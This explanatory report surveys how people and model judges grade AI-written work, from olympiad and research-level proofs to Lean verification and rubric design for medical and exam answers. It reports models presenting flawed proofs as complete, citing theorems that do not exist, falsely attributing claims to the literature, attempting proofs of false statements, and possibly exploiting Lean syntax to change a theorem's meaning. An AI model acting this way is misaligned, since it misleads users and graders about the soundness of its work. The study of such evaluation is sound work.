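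For longer solutions, graders could record a verdict on the reasoning before they see the reference answer and another afterwards. When Yeadon and colleagues tried a version of this with their model checkers, the checkers named the exact first false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections to solutions whose final answers were right. Researchers who use this method with people should keep both verdicts and have someone review any objection that a grader drops after learning that the answer was correct.

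## How do experts grade mathematical proofs written by models?

Experts grade a proof by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. The conclusion alone earns almost no credit, because most proof problems state it ("Prove that ...") or make it easy to guess. A proof fails if its justification is false, because the justification is what the problem asks for, whereas a household plan can still work when the reason given for it is false.

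Luong and colleagues give an example from their olympiad benchmarks, which asks for every function g that is strictly increasing, takes every real value, and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried straight lines, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so b is 0 and a is 5 or −4, and only a = 5 makes the function increase. o3 then concluded that g(x) = 5x was the unique solution. This is true, but o3 had ruled out only other straight lines. An olympiad grader would give the solution few points or none, though a grader who only checked the final answer against a key would mark it correct.

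The missing part is most of the problem. One way to supply it is:

1. Let c = g(0). Putting x = 0 into the equation gives g(c) = c. Putting x = c then gives c = c + 20c, so c is 0.
2. Take any positive x and apply g again and again, both forwards and backwards. (Going backwards is possible because g is increasing and takes every value.) Each number in the resulting sequence is the previous one plus 20 times the one before that, so the nth number has the form A × 5ⁿ + B × (−4)ⁿ.
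3. Every number in the sequence is positive, because g is increasing and g(0) = 0. Going backwards, the second term shrinks more slowly than the first and keeps changing sign, so some numbers would be negative unless B is 0.
4. Therefore g(x) = 5x. The same argument works for negative x.

### Seven points per problem

Graders at mathematical olympiads, the leading contests for school pupils, traditionally mark each problem out of seven. They follow a marking scheme that lists the points for particular partial results. According to Luong and colleagues, most solutions are either essentially correct and get 5 to 7 points, or leave the problem unsolved and get 0 to 2. Graders' scores tend to be consistent because schemes usually cover the one or two most common approaches, and contestants rarely find a completely different one.

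*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) includes the grading scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d for all sufficiently large odd n. For example, if k is 3 and n is 5, the base is 10 and the digits of 125 are 1, 2 and 5. If n is 25, the base is 50 and the digits of 15,625 are 6, 12 and 25.

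In this table, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, "mod" means the remainder after division, and i is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The formulas in the second and third rows are more detailed than the scheme's own descriptions.

| Step | Points | What the solution has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Find a formula for each digit | 1 | The digit is ⌊nᵏ / (2n)ⁱ⌋ mod 2n |
| Swap the rounding and the remainder | 3 | The digit is also ⌊(nᵏ⁻ⁱ mod 2ⁱ⁺¹n) / 2ⁱ⌋ |
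| Find a lower bound | 2 | The remainder in brackets is a positive multiple of n, so the digit is at least ⌊n / 2ⁱ⌋ |
| Finish | 1 | Some value of N is large enough, and nᵏ has at most k digits |

Suppose a solution completes the first three steps and correctly chooses N = 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), but doesn't show that nᵏ has at most k digits. It gets 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 6 points. The missing step takes only one line, since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ. Suppose another solution states the formula, works out the digits for n = 5, 15 and 25, and asserts that they will keep growing. It gets 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 point, even though all its statements are true.

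The points reflect how much each step contributes to the proof. The swap in the second row can take a single line, but it is worth three points because the rest of the proof is fairly routine.

### The 2025 USA olympiad

Petrov and colleagues used schemes like this one to grade eleven models on all six USAMO problems. They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have seen the solutions. Each model attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions.

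Each of the four graders had been on their national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for it. They first held a trial session on three problems from 2024 to settle misunderstandings. Two of them then graded each problem independently and wrote down their reasons for any partial credit. The olympiad publishes no official grading scheme, so the graders wrote their own from solutions on a mathematics forum, after checking that these were correct. They could award points to a solution that used a different approach.

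The graders didn't know which model had written each solution, except for five models that joined the study later and were not fully anonymous. The four best-scoring models were all among these five. This is probably because newer models were better, since the gap is far too large for slight favoritism to explain, but the incomplete anonymity weakens the comparison between the early and late models.

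The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The top four earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained and sorted it into one of four classes:

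- **Logic**: a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then treated it as proved for all of them.
- **Assumption**: an unproven or false assumption. o3-mini silently assumed that a point lay outside a circle.
- **Creativity**: a strategy that could not work. In a problem about a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob wins, but Alice has a winning strategy.
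- **Algebra or arithmetic**: a critical miscalculation.

Logic errors were the most common. The definition is stricter than the one Yeadon and colleagues used for physics solutions, under which a missing derivation was not an error if the claim was plausible. In a proof, the missing derivation may be what the problem asks for. o3-mini often labeled such steps "trivial".

The models presented nearly every solution as complete. The exceptions that Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Human contestants who fail usually know it, so a grader can often find the gap by looking at where they stop. The models' solutions gave graders little such help. In its weakest solutions, including all four attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find anywhere.

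Problem 5 asks for all values of k with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to end every solution with a single boxed value.

The marks don't measure elegance. Nine of the 44 solutions to Problem 4, a geometry problem, were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculation instead of geometric insight. An olympiad grader gives such a proof full marks, whereas MacGyver's graders would probably have called it inefficient.

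### Model judges that gave far too many points

Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace their graders with three language models. They gave each model judge the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded solution. These are the average totals out of 42 for six of the eleven models:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
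|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 regularly awarded points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points where people had given 0.9, about 22 times as many. The inflation also destroyed the ranking. By o3-mini's marks, the worst model in the table beat the best, and QwQ beat everyone.

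o4-mini was much closer to the human graders, but not equally close for every model. Across all eleven models, it gave the four from OpenAI, its own developer, an average of 8.5 points more than people did, and the other seven an average of 2.8 points more. This may not be favoritism toward a relative. Petrov and colleagues found that OpenAI's models generally wrote clearer solutions, so the judge could have been rewarding clear writing.

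### Four labels instead of eight scores

Luong and colleagues simplified the olympiad scale for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Their guidelines have four labels:

| Label | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | Complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | Minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | Mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
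| Incorrect | 0 | Completely wrong or irrelevant |

The gap between 1 and 6 follows olympiad practice, in which few solutions receive scores in between. The human experts could still give any whole number from 0 to 7 when none of the four scores seemed right.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, also used four levels to grade 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They avoided the full scale because they expected graders to be less consistent on it and to need much more time. However, their levels have different boundaries from those of Luong and colleagues. In *RefGrader*, a proof that establishes substantial parts of the argument but omits one non-trivial part is "almost correct", a level equated with 4 or 5 olympiad points. Under the rubric that Luong and colleagues wrote for their automatic grader, a solution that doesn't prove a major component can't get 6 points, and the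 next score down is 1. Results from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, even though both use the word "almost" to label a level.

Graders still disagree on some proofs when they use a coarser scale. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% for competitions in which graders only pass or fail a proof.

### Short answers and full proofs

GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, correctly answered 65.6% of Luong and colleagues' 400 short-answer problems. Human experts gave its proofs for the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench 20.0% of the available points.

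The two sets contain different problems, so the gap does not directly measure how often GPT-5 found a correct answer without a valid proof. The sets are fairly similar in intended difficulty. The advanced set consists of five complete olympiad papers, which normally have two easy, two medium and two hard problems each, and about a third of the short-answer problems are at each of these levels. A bigger difference is that olympiad medalists wrote 18 of the advanced problems from scratch, whereas the short-answer problems are altered versions of old ones, which may have been in the models' training data.

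Novelty can't explain the whole gap either. GPT-5 scored 15.9% on the new problems, 19.0% on the USAMO 2025 problems and 33.3% on reworked problems from the 2024 IMO. All three scores are far below 65.6%, so having to write a proof probably made a large difference. On the 30 basic problems, which exclude the hardest level, GPT-5 scored 59.0%.

### Where the automatic proof grader erred

Luong and colleagues showed with their answer checker that comparing answers with a key is easy to automate. For proofs, they built a separate tool, ProofAutoGrader, which prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to score a proof 7, 6, 1 or 0, given the problem, a reference solution and problem-specific guidelines.

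Its average scores for 14 public models correlated strongly with the experts' averages, at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. It can therefore rank models well, but each average covers 30 problems, so mistakes on individual proofs partly cancel out.

One such mistake concerned four positive numbers x, y, z and t, with sum S and product P. The solver may assume that 2S ≥ P, and by a standard inequality, S is at least four times the fourth root of P. From these, the model concluded that eight times the fourth root of P is at least P. This doesn't follow, because both facts only give lower bounds on 2S and don't show which bound is larger. The numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 are a counterexample. Their sum is 14 and their product is 20, so the assumption holds, but eight times the fourth root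 of 20 is only about 16.9. The human grader gave the proof 0 points, but ProofAutoGrader approved the faulty step.

In another case, ProofAutoGrader was too harsh. A model found a new proof of a geometry problem, unlike anything in the guidelines, but left a necessary condition out of its main lemma. With that condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works. ProofAutoGrader gave the proof 0 points because the lemma was false as written, while the human expert gave it 6. The expert had considered how hard the error would be to repair, which requires understanding how the proof was meant to work. Mahdavi and colleagues make a similar point that being able to solve a problem one way isn't enough to judge how much partial credit an unfinished attempt by another method deserves.

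Luong and colleagues released IMO-GradingBench to help others study such errors. It contains 1,000 proofs with human scores, split roughly equally among the four labels. A model judge is given the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or guidelines, and chooses a label. The best of the five models they tested, o3, chose the same label as the experts 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Some of the misses are small, since a one-point difference can change the label from "partial" (a score of 3) to "almost" (a score of 4).

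### Contests in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. *MathArena* (2025), from a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, reported that models scored below 40% on that summer's IMO. By spring 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the new USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. GPT-5.5 lost only 3 of 168 points across four attempts at each of the six problems.

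The MathArena team graded these proofs in two stages. A jury of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) proposed the scores, and then people reviewed every solution. The reviewers changed very little:

| Model that wrote the proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | GPT-5.4 alone | Jury | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
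| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |

The scores from the jury and from GPT-5.4 on its own were very close to the final scores, a large improvement on the judges of 2025. Gemini and Claude still scored the weaker proofs too high. But reviewers set the final scores by revising the jury's rather than grading independently. If a reviewer missed an error that the jury had also missed, the table would show perfect agreement.

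Other contests provided more independent grading. The official jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, graded a set of model solutions without knowing that a model had written them. The jury of the Putnam, the main American contest for undergraduates, graded six sets knowing that models had written them. One system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86% on the Putnam, which would have placed it in the top three among human participants.

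The models' overconfidence has been more persistent. The MathArena team altered 87 claims from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the claim as false or said that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time, although its olympiad proofs were almost as good as GPT-5.5's. Grading this test is much easier than grading a proof, because the judge only has to check whether the model tried to prove the claim.

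### Refereeing research proofs

New research problems have no ready-made marking scheme, so graders have to work more like journal referees. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions. Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

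About 30 specialists met at Harvard to grade the solutions, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' names. Two or three of them judged each solution, and an editorial board combined their reports into one verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
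| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call a revision minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. This test is easier to apply than the phrase "minor errors" in Luong and colleagues' guidelines, because referees can decide by asking whether the correction would need checking.

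Even so, the referees debated whether one solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence) needed major revisions or should be rejected. The solution relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only partial ideas. The editors rejected the solution.

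The referees noticed that models often proved the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". In the most blatant case, a solution cited a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees caught this. In a subtler case, a solution about random processes cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error a non-specialist could easily have missed. Checking a proof at this level therefore includes checking its references.

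Abouzaid and colleagues put correctness first, telling referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. One solution to a geometry problem followed a published paper line by line in places, down to the labels in its argument, without citing it. The solution received minor revisions, though a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. Three referees called a solution to the random-process problem essentially flawless, although it differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. Graders who only looked for the steps of the human proof might have marked it down.

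### What changes when a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. The writer states the theorem and every step in code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. The program rejects steps justified only as "trivial" and citations of theorems that don't exist.

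In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model, Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that the community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

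People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. For example, the olympiad problem about digits asks for a single N that works for every odd n larger than N. Suppose someone instead wrote in Lean that, for every odd n, there is an N such that the digits are large whenever n is greater than N. That statement is trivially true, because one can choose N = n, and n is never greater than itself. Lean would accept this one-line proof, and only a person who compared the code with the original problem would notice the mistake. People also have to check any new definitions that the statement uses.

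For a set of 41 theorems from recent papers, the MathArena team uses a language model to translate each statement into Lean, and a human expert checks the translation. A program then checks the proofs and makes sure the tested model hasn't used a trick of Lean's syntax to change what the statement means. The expert checks each statement once, however many models attempt it. In May 2026, the best models proved only 17.1% of these theorems.

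Formal checking also loses information that human graders provide. Petrov and colleagues note that a minor error can cause a checker to reject an otherwise valid proof, so a proof worth 6 points and one worth 0 may both fail. Mahdavi and colleagues add that formal proofs are harder for people to read. Even when a formal proof is correct, the prose explanation published with it could contain a false step. Every solution in the USAMO and First Proof tests came only in prose, so experts had to read them.

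## Which rubric designs make human grades reliable?

Graders agree most when a rubric asks whether the answer contains something specific, such as a particular treatment. Turning a vague question into a yes/no question doesn't have the same effect. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and exams, because few researchers have compared rubrics on household problems.

### One score or several?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics into three types. Graders give one overall judgment with a holistic rubric, score several qualities separately with an analytic rubric, and judge small yes/no criteria with an atomic rubric.

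The usual argument for separate questions is that a grader who likes one thing about an answer tends to mark everything else up too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with model judges, add that researchers can use separate scores, but not an overall score, to find which criteria are unreliable.

However, the separate scores may be less reliable than their total. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed trained raters' grades for 631 German-language responses by economics and medicine students. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters. On a question about nudging people to save energy, the students' average score had an alpha of 0.653, higher than the alpha for any of the six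 criteria that contribute to it.

Averaging helps because some of the raters' disagreements cancel out. But this average is not a holistic grade, because nobody asked the raters for an overall impression. The result supports asking separate questions and averaging the answers, at least when a strength on one criterion can reasonably make up for a weakness on another. That is often true of essays, but if a household plan can't work, being short doesn't make up for it.

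Extra questions also take time, and some produce little information. In the physics pilot, Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to judge each solution's coherence, and 92.2% of the 103 judgments had the same value. An annotator could have matched nearly all of them by giving that value every time without reading the solutions. A question about the type of error was only slightly more informative, since 74.5% of its 98 judgments fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions.

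*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* gives an even clearer example. Three clinicians judged 120 questions that language models had written for patients to ask their doctors about laboratory tests. All three marked every question as clearly phrased, so they agreed perfectly, but the criterion couldn't distinguish good questions from bad ones. A small pilot is a cheap way to find such criteria before paying people to apply them thousands of times.

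### Scales and yes/no criteria

On a Likert scale, graders rate how far they agree with a statement such as "This answer is complete", or how good something is, for example from 1 to 5. Two graders with the same opinion of an answer can still give it different scores.

*The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* reports very unreliable grades from agree/disagree scales, which experts used to rate models' answers to simulated clinical questions for completeness, empathy, clarity and length. The four intraclass correlations ranged from −0.180 to 0.054. An intraclass correlation is close to 1 when differences in ratings mostly reflect differences between the answers, and close to 0 when they mostly reflect the raters. The correlations were probably low partly because the experts liked most of the answers (65% to 79% of ratings were positive), which left little real variation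 for them to agree about.

*A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar et al., 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two formats. Experts and non-experts graded models' answers to questions about conditions such as diabetes and obesity, using either Likert scales or a longer list of precise yes/no criteria. The list was adaptive, so graders saw only the criteria relevant to each question. In both groups, graders agreed with each other more when they used the yes/no criteria, and grading took about half as long.

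That is a strong practical reason to use the adaptive list, but the rubrics differed in more than the number of options. The yes/no criteria were also narrower and better matched to each question, and either difference could explain much of the improvement.

Yes/no criteria can make grades on exam questions very reliable. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers graded five models' answers to 11 subquestions from Brazilian university entrance exams. They gave the same verdict on 94.5% of 200 criteria, with a kappa of 0.820.

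But scales can also work well. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers about oral cancer on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. These figures describe the average of the three reviewers' scores, which is more stable than one reviewer's score. The standard conversion for three raters is:

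single-rater reliability = A / (3 − 2A)

Here A is the reliability of the average, which comes to about 0.89 for accuracy and 0.48 for clarity. The clinical questions came from a German guideline, so reviewers could judge accuracy against an agreed text, but they had nothing similar for clarity. The subject of a rubric question seems to have mattered more than its number of answer options.

Raw agreement also favours yes/no criteria for the trivial reason that graders agree by chance more often with two options than with five. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a model judge matched the reference label on 87.0% of yes/no verdicts about factual accuracy and on 38% to 58% of ratings on four graded scales, but 85% to 93% of the graded ratings were within one step of the reference. For many purposes, rating an answer 4 instead of 5 matters much less than calling a false answer true.

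### When a yes/no question hides a scale

Baumartz and colleagues analysed a yes/no criterion for whether a student's response contained coherent economic argumentation. On the nudging question, its alpha was only 0.173, and the raters were unanimous on fewer than half of the responses. The same raters agreed better on two criteria with more options, a coherence scale from 0 to 3 (0.302) and a count of up to four arguments (0.311). On two other economics questions, the yes/no criterion's alpha was higher but still poor (0.360 and 0.362).

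Coherence comes in degrees, and the form doesn't define how coherent an argument must be to get a "yes", so each rater has to choose a threshold. With a scale, raters could still disagree, but two who differ slightly would give neighbouring scores instead of opposite ones.

Another criterion, whether the response reached a clear conclusion, had an alpha of 0.035 on the nudging question and 0.535 on a question about where to relocate a startup. So a criterion that is reliable on one problem may be unreliable on another.

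Many medical criteria checked whether a response named a particular diagnosis, treatment or complication, and several had alphas above 0.9. In medicine, 32 of 72 measures reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement, compared with 5 of 31 in economics. Those five were all either the total score or a basic check that the student had made a serious attempt, so none of the economics criteria that assessed content reached that level.

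Experts have the same difficulty with thresholds. The three clinicians who judged the patients' questions also marked each one as clinically valid or not. Two of them said yes at least 97% of the time, while the third said yes to 61% of one model's questions and 43% of the other's. The third clinician may have been too strict or the only one reading carefully, and a yes/no rubric can't show which.

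A better rubric would replace "coherent argumentation" with several specific points a rater can look for in the answer. For the nudging question, the rater might check whether the student gives a reason why nudging would save energy, names a drawback, and explains which matters more. The last check still requires judgment, but less than rating coherence does.

### Criteria for one problem or for all problems

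A general criterion such as "Is the answer complete?" can be applied to any problem, but the grader has to decide what a complete answer would contain. A problem-specific criterion specifies this in advance.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) uses both case-specific rubrics and general five-point scales. Researchers ranked doctors and two AI systems on simulated consultations, and for ten scenarios they could compare the rankings from two patient actors. On the case-specific rubrics, the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.545 to 0.915. The general scales were reasonably reliable for medical history, diagnosis and the accuracy of information, but unreliable for explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns. So a general criterion can also be reliable if it concerns something graders can check.

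The largest collection of problem-specific criteria is in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies 41,180 of these criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries. It reports that about 85% each apply to only one conversation, while the rest are shared across conversations, and that about 30% describe something a good answer should avoid.

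The evidence on physician agreement in HealthBench covers only its 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met these criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and fully agreed in 77.5%. HealthBench's own report says agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, so the two figures must use different measures. Even 77.5% is not impressive, because physicians said "met" 77% of the time and would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. The resulting kappa is roughly 0.36.

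HealthBench therefore shows that many physicians can write detailed criteria, but not that they agree when applying the conversation-specific ones. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on agreement. Cancer specialists in training wrote 3,130 criteria for 282 real questions from patients with pancreatic cancer and their families. Two of them independently applied 424 of the criteria and reached a kappa of 0.518. This is higher than the rough figure for HealthBench's shared criteria, although the answers and graders were different. It is well below what the exam graders achieved.

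Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion physicians were applying explained less than 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Missing information in the conversation was a clearer cause. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the patient had left out context or used ambiguous words, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer. Missing information still accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

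Still, this suggests checking the problem before rewriting the rubric. In the candle problem, for instance, no criterion can make up for not knowing how thick the candle is.

Writing criteria for every problem takes a lot of work, so researchers often combine shared criteria with problem-specific ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, and about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case. Complex cases have more of these unique criteria than simple ones. A rubric for MacGyver could likewise combine shared questions about feasibility with a few facts specific to each set of tools.

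### Who should write the criteria?

A cheaper option is to have a language model write the rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers, one of which people had already judged to be better. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote up to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Two other people then used rubrics to choose the better answer in 100 of the pairs. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% of the time with rubrics by Gemini, Google's model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

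The gap is very large, but it might be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. They also didn't test people without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the human-written criteria helped graders and how much the model-written ones misled them.

One of their examples resembles MacGyver's unsolvable problems. A user asked for a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and define a smaller task. The model-written rubric treated the request as feasible and required particular programming tools. Under the model-written rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query passed, while one that acknowledged the problem failed. A grader using a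 similar rubric on MacGyver would give credit to plans for solving unsolvable problems.

Model-written rubrics may be less of a problem when researchers only want to rank models. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 to write rubrics for the cancer questions, the models' scores rose by 17.9 points on average, but their order stayed much the same. A ranking doesn't show whether an answer is good enough, however, which is what a patient needs to know.

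### What yes/no criteria leave out

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no checklists give up some nuance to be easy to verify. The checklists don't record how severe a failure is, so a plan with one step that needs a small correction can get the same "no" for feasibility as a plan that would ruin the user's belongings. HealthBench partly solves this with its points, because a dangerous omission can lose an answer more points than an awkward sentence. But someone has to choose the point values, and an answer can still earn enough points on minor criteria to hide a serious failure.

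Another solution is a scale with a description of each level. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) has a model judge use one to score MacGyver answers for feasibility. An answer gets 4 if it has minor gaps, 3 if it has a clear flaw that the user could still patch, and 2 if it would not work as written. However, the lowest score is for misjudging whether the problem is solvable, which is a different kind of mistake. The scale also has no level for an answer that correctly calls a problem unsolvable but gives a false reason.

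Separate criteria can also miss how the parts of a plan interact. Suppose a rubric for draining a paddling pool has separate criteria for filling the hose with water, putting one end in the pool and laying the other end downhill. An answer could include all three steps but say to lay the far end downhill before the near end is under water. The hose would empty and no water would flow from the pool, yet the answer would meet every criterion. The rubric also needs a criterion for whether the steps work together.

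The hardest part of designing a rubric is allowing for good solutions that its author didn't think of. A criterion such as "rolls the dough with the wine bottle" is easy to apply, but it rules out a good solution that uses the water jug. "Flattens the dough evenly" allows both, but the grader has to picture the result and judge it. So the criteria that produce the most agreement are often also the most likely to exclude an original answer. Olympiad graders award points for valid approaches outside the marking scheme, so they have to be able to recognise a valid approach without its help.

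Rubric writers also fail to foresee some errors. In *PanCanBench*, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score but made factual errors more often than the company's GPT models. A smaller model described a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy, and Zhao and colleagues needed a separate fact-checking procedure to find such mistakes.

Reading some answers before writing the rubric would help with both problems. Zhao and colleagues gave their specialists sample answers from four models, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues hid the answers so that their criteria wouldn't favour any of them. A reasonable compromise is to write the rubric after reading answers from a pilot, then use it to grade different answers.

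### Examples, question order and written reasons

Worked examples are most useful near the boundary between two labels. Physicians rarely disagreed about HealthBench answers that were clearly good. Borgohain and Mariathas find disagreement in 38.5% of cases when the answer's pass rate was below half, but in 1.9% when it was above 94%. The gap is partly arithmetic, since a pass rate close to 100% leaves little room for disagreement, but it is a good guide to where graders need help.

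MacGyver's candle example is a good start, but its infeasible solution has two faults, so graders can't tell from it whether one fault alone would make a solution infeasible. Two solutions that differ in a single detail would show the boundary between feasible and infeasible more clearly.

Evidence that examples improve grades comes mostly from model judges, and the effect is modest. When Rao and Callison-Burch showed a model judge five graded examples for a college chemistry exam, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced passes and failures in the examples so that the judge couldn't infer how often to say "yes". That precaution makes sense for people too. Tan and colleagues did the opposite when they told their student graders what share of answers to expect in each category.

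The order of the questions matters when one depends on another, as efficiency depends on feasibility in MacGyver's checking form. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* also uses a branching rubric, to grade how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Agreement between clinicians was about 0.77 after correction for chance, so graders can agree well when they use a branching rubric. The study doesn't compare this rubric with one where every grader answers every question.

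Branching also reduces the number of votes on the later questions. If each of three graders has a 70% chance of calling a borderline plan feasible, all three will reach the efficiency question only 34% of the time (0.7³). Researchers can avoid this if they first settle feasibility by majority vote and then ask all three graders about efficiency.

Several studies also require graders to write a reason, as in MacGyver's comparison form and the grading of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. None tests whether this makes people's grades more reliable. Written reasons do make the grades easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether two graders who both wrote "infeasible" objected to the same step. Naming the faulty step is probably enough, and is much faster than writing a paragraph.

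Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason for every verdict too, but warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, which people also produce. Their framework also lets the judge answer "cannot assess", which is better than forcing a guess when the problem leaves something out.

### Choosing and training graders

Qualification tests and practice sessions are common, but there is little evidence of how much they help. Tian and colleagues, for instance, don't report how well workers who hadn't passed MacGyver's qualification tasks would have agreed.

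Training raters is not enough to make a vague criterion reliable. The raters in the student study heard explanations of the tasks and criteria, graded some trial responses and discussed the results, but their agreement on economic argumentation was still only 0.173. In the physics pilot, annotators had nine worked solutions and a training video, yet they often disagreed about which step contained the first error. Both groups might have agreed even less without training.

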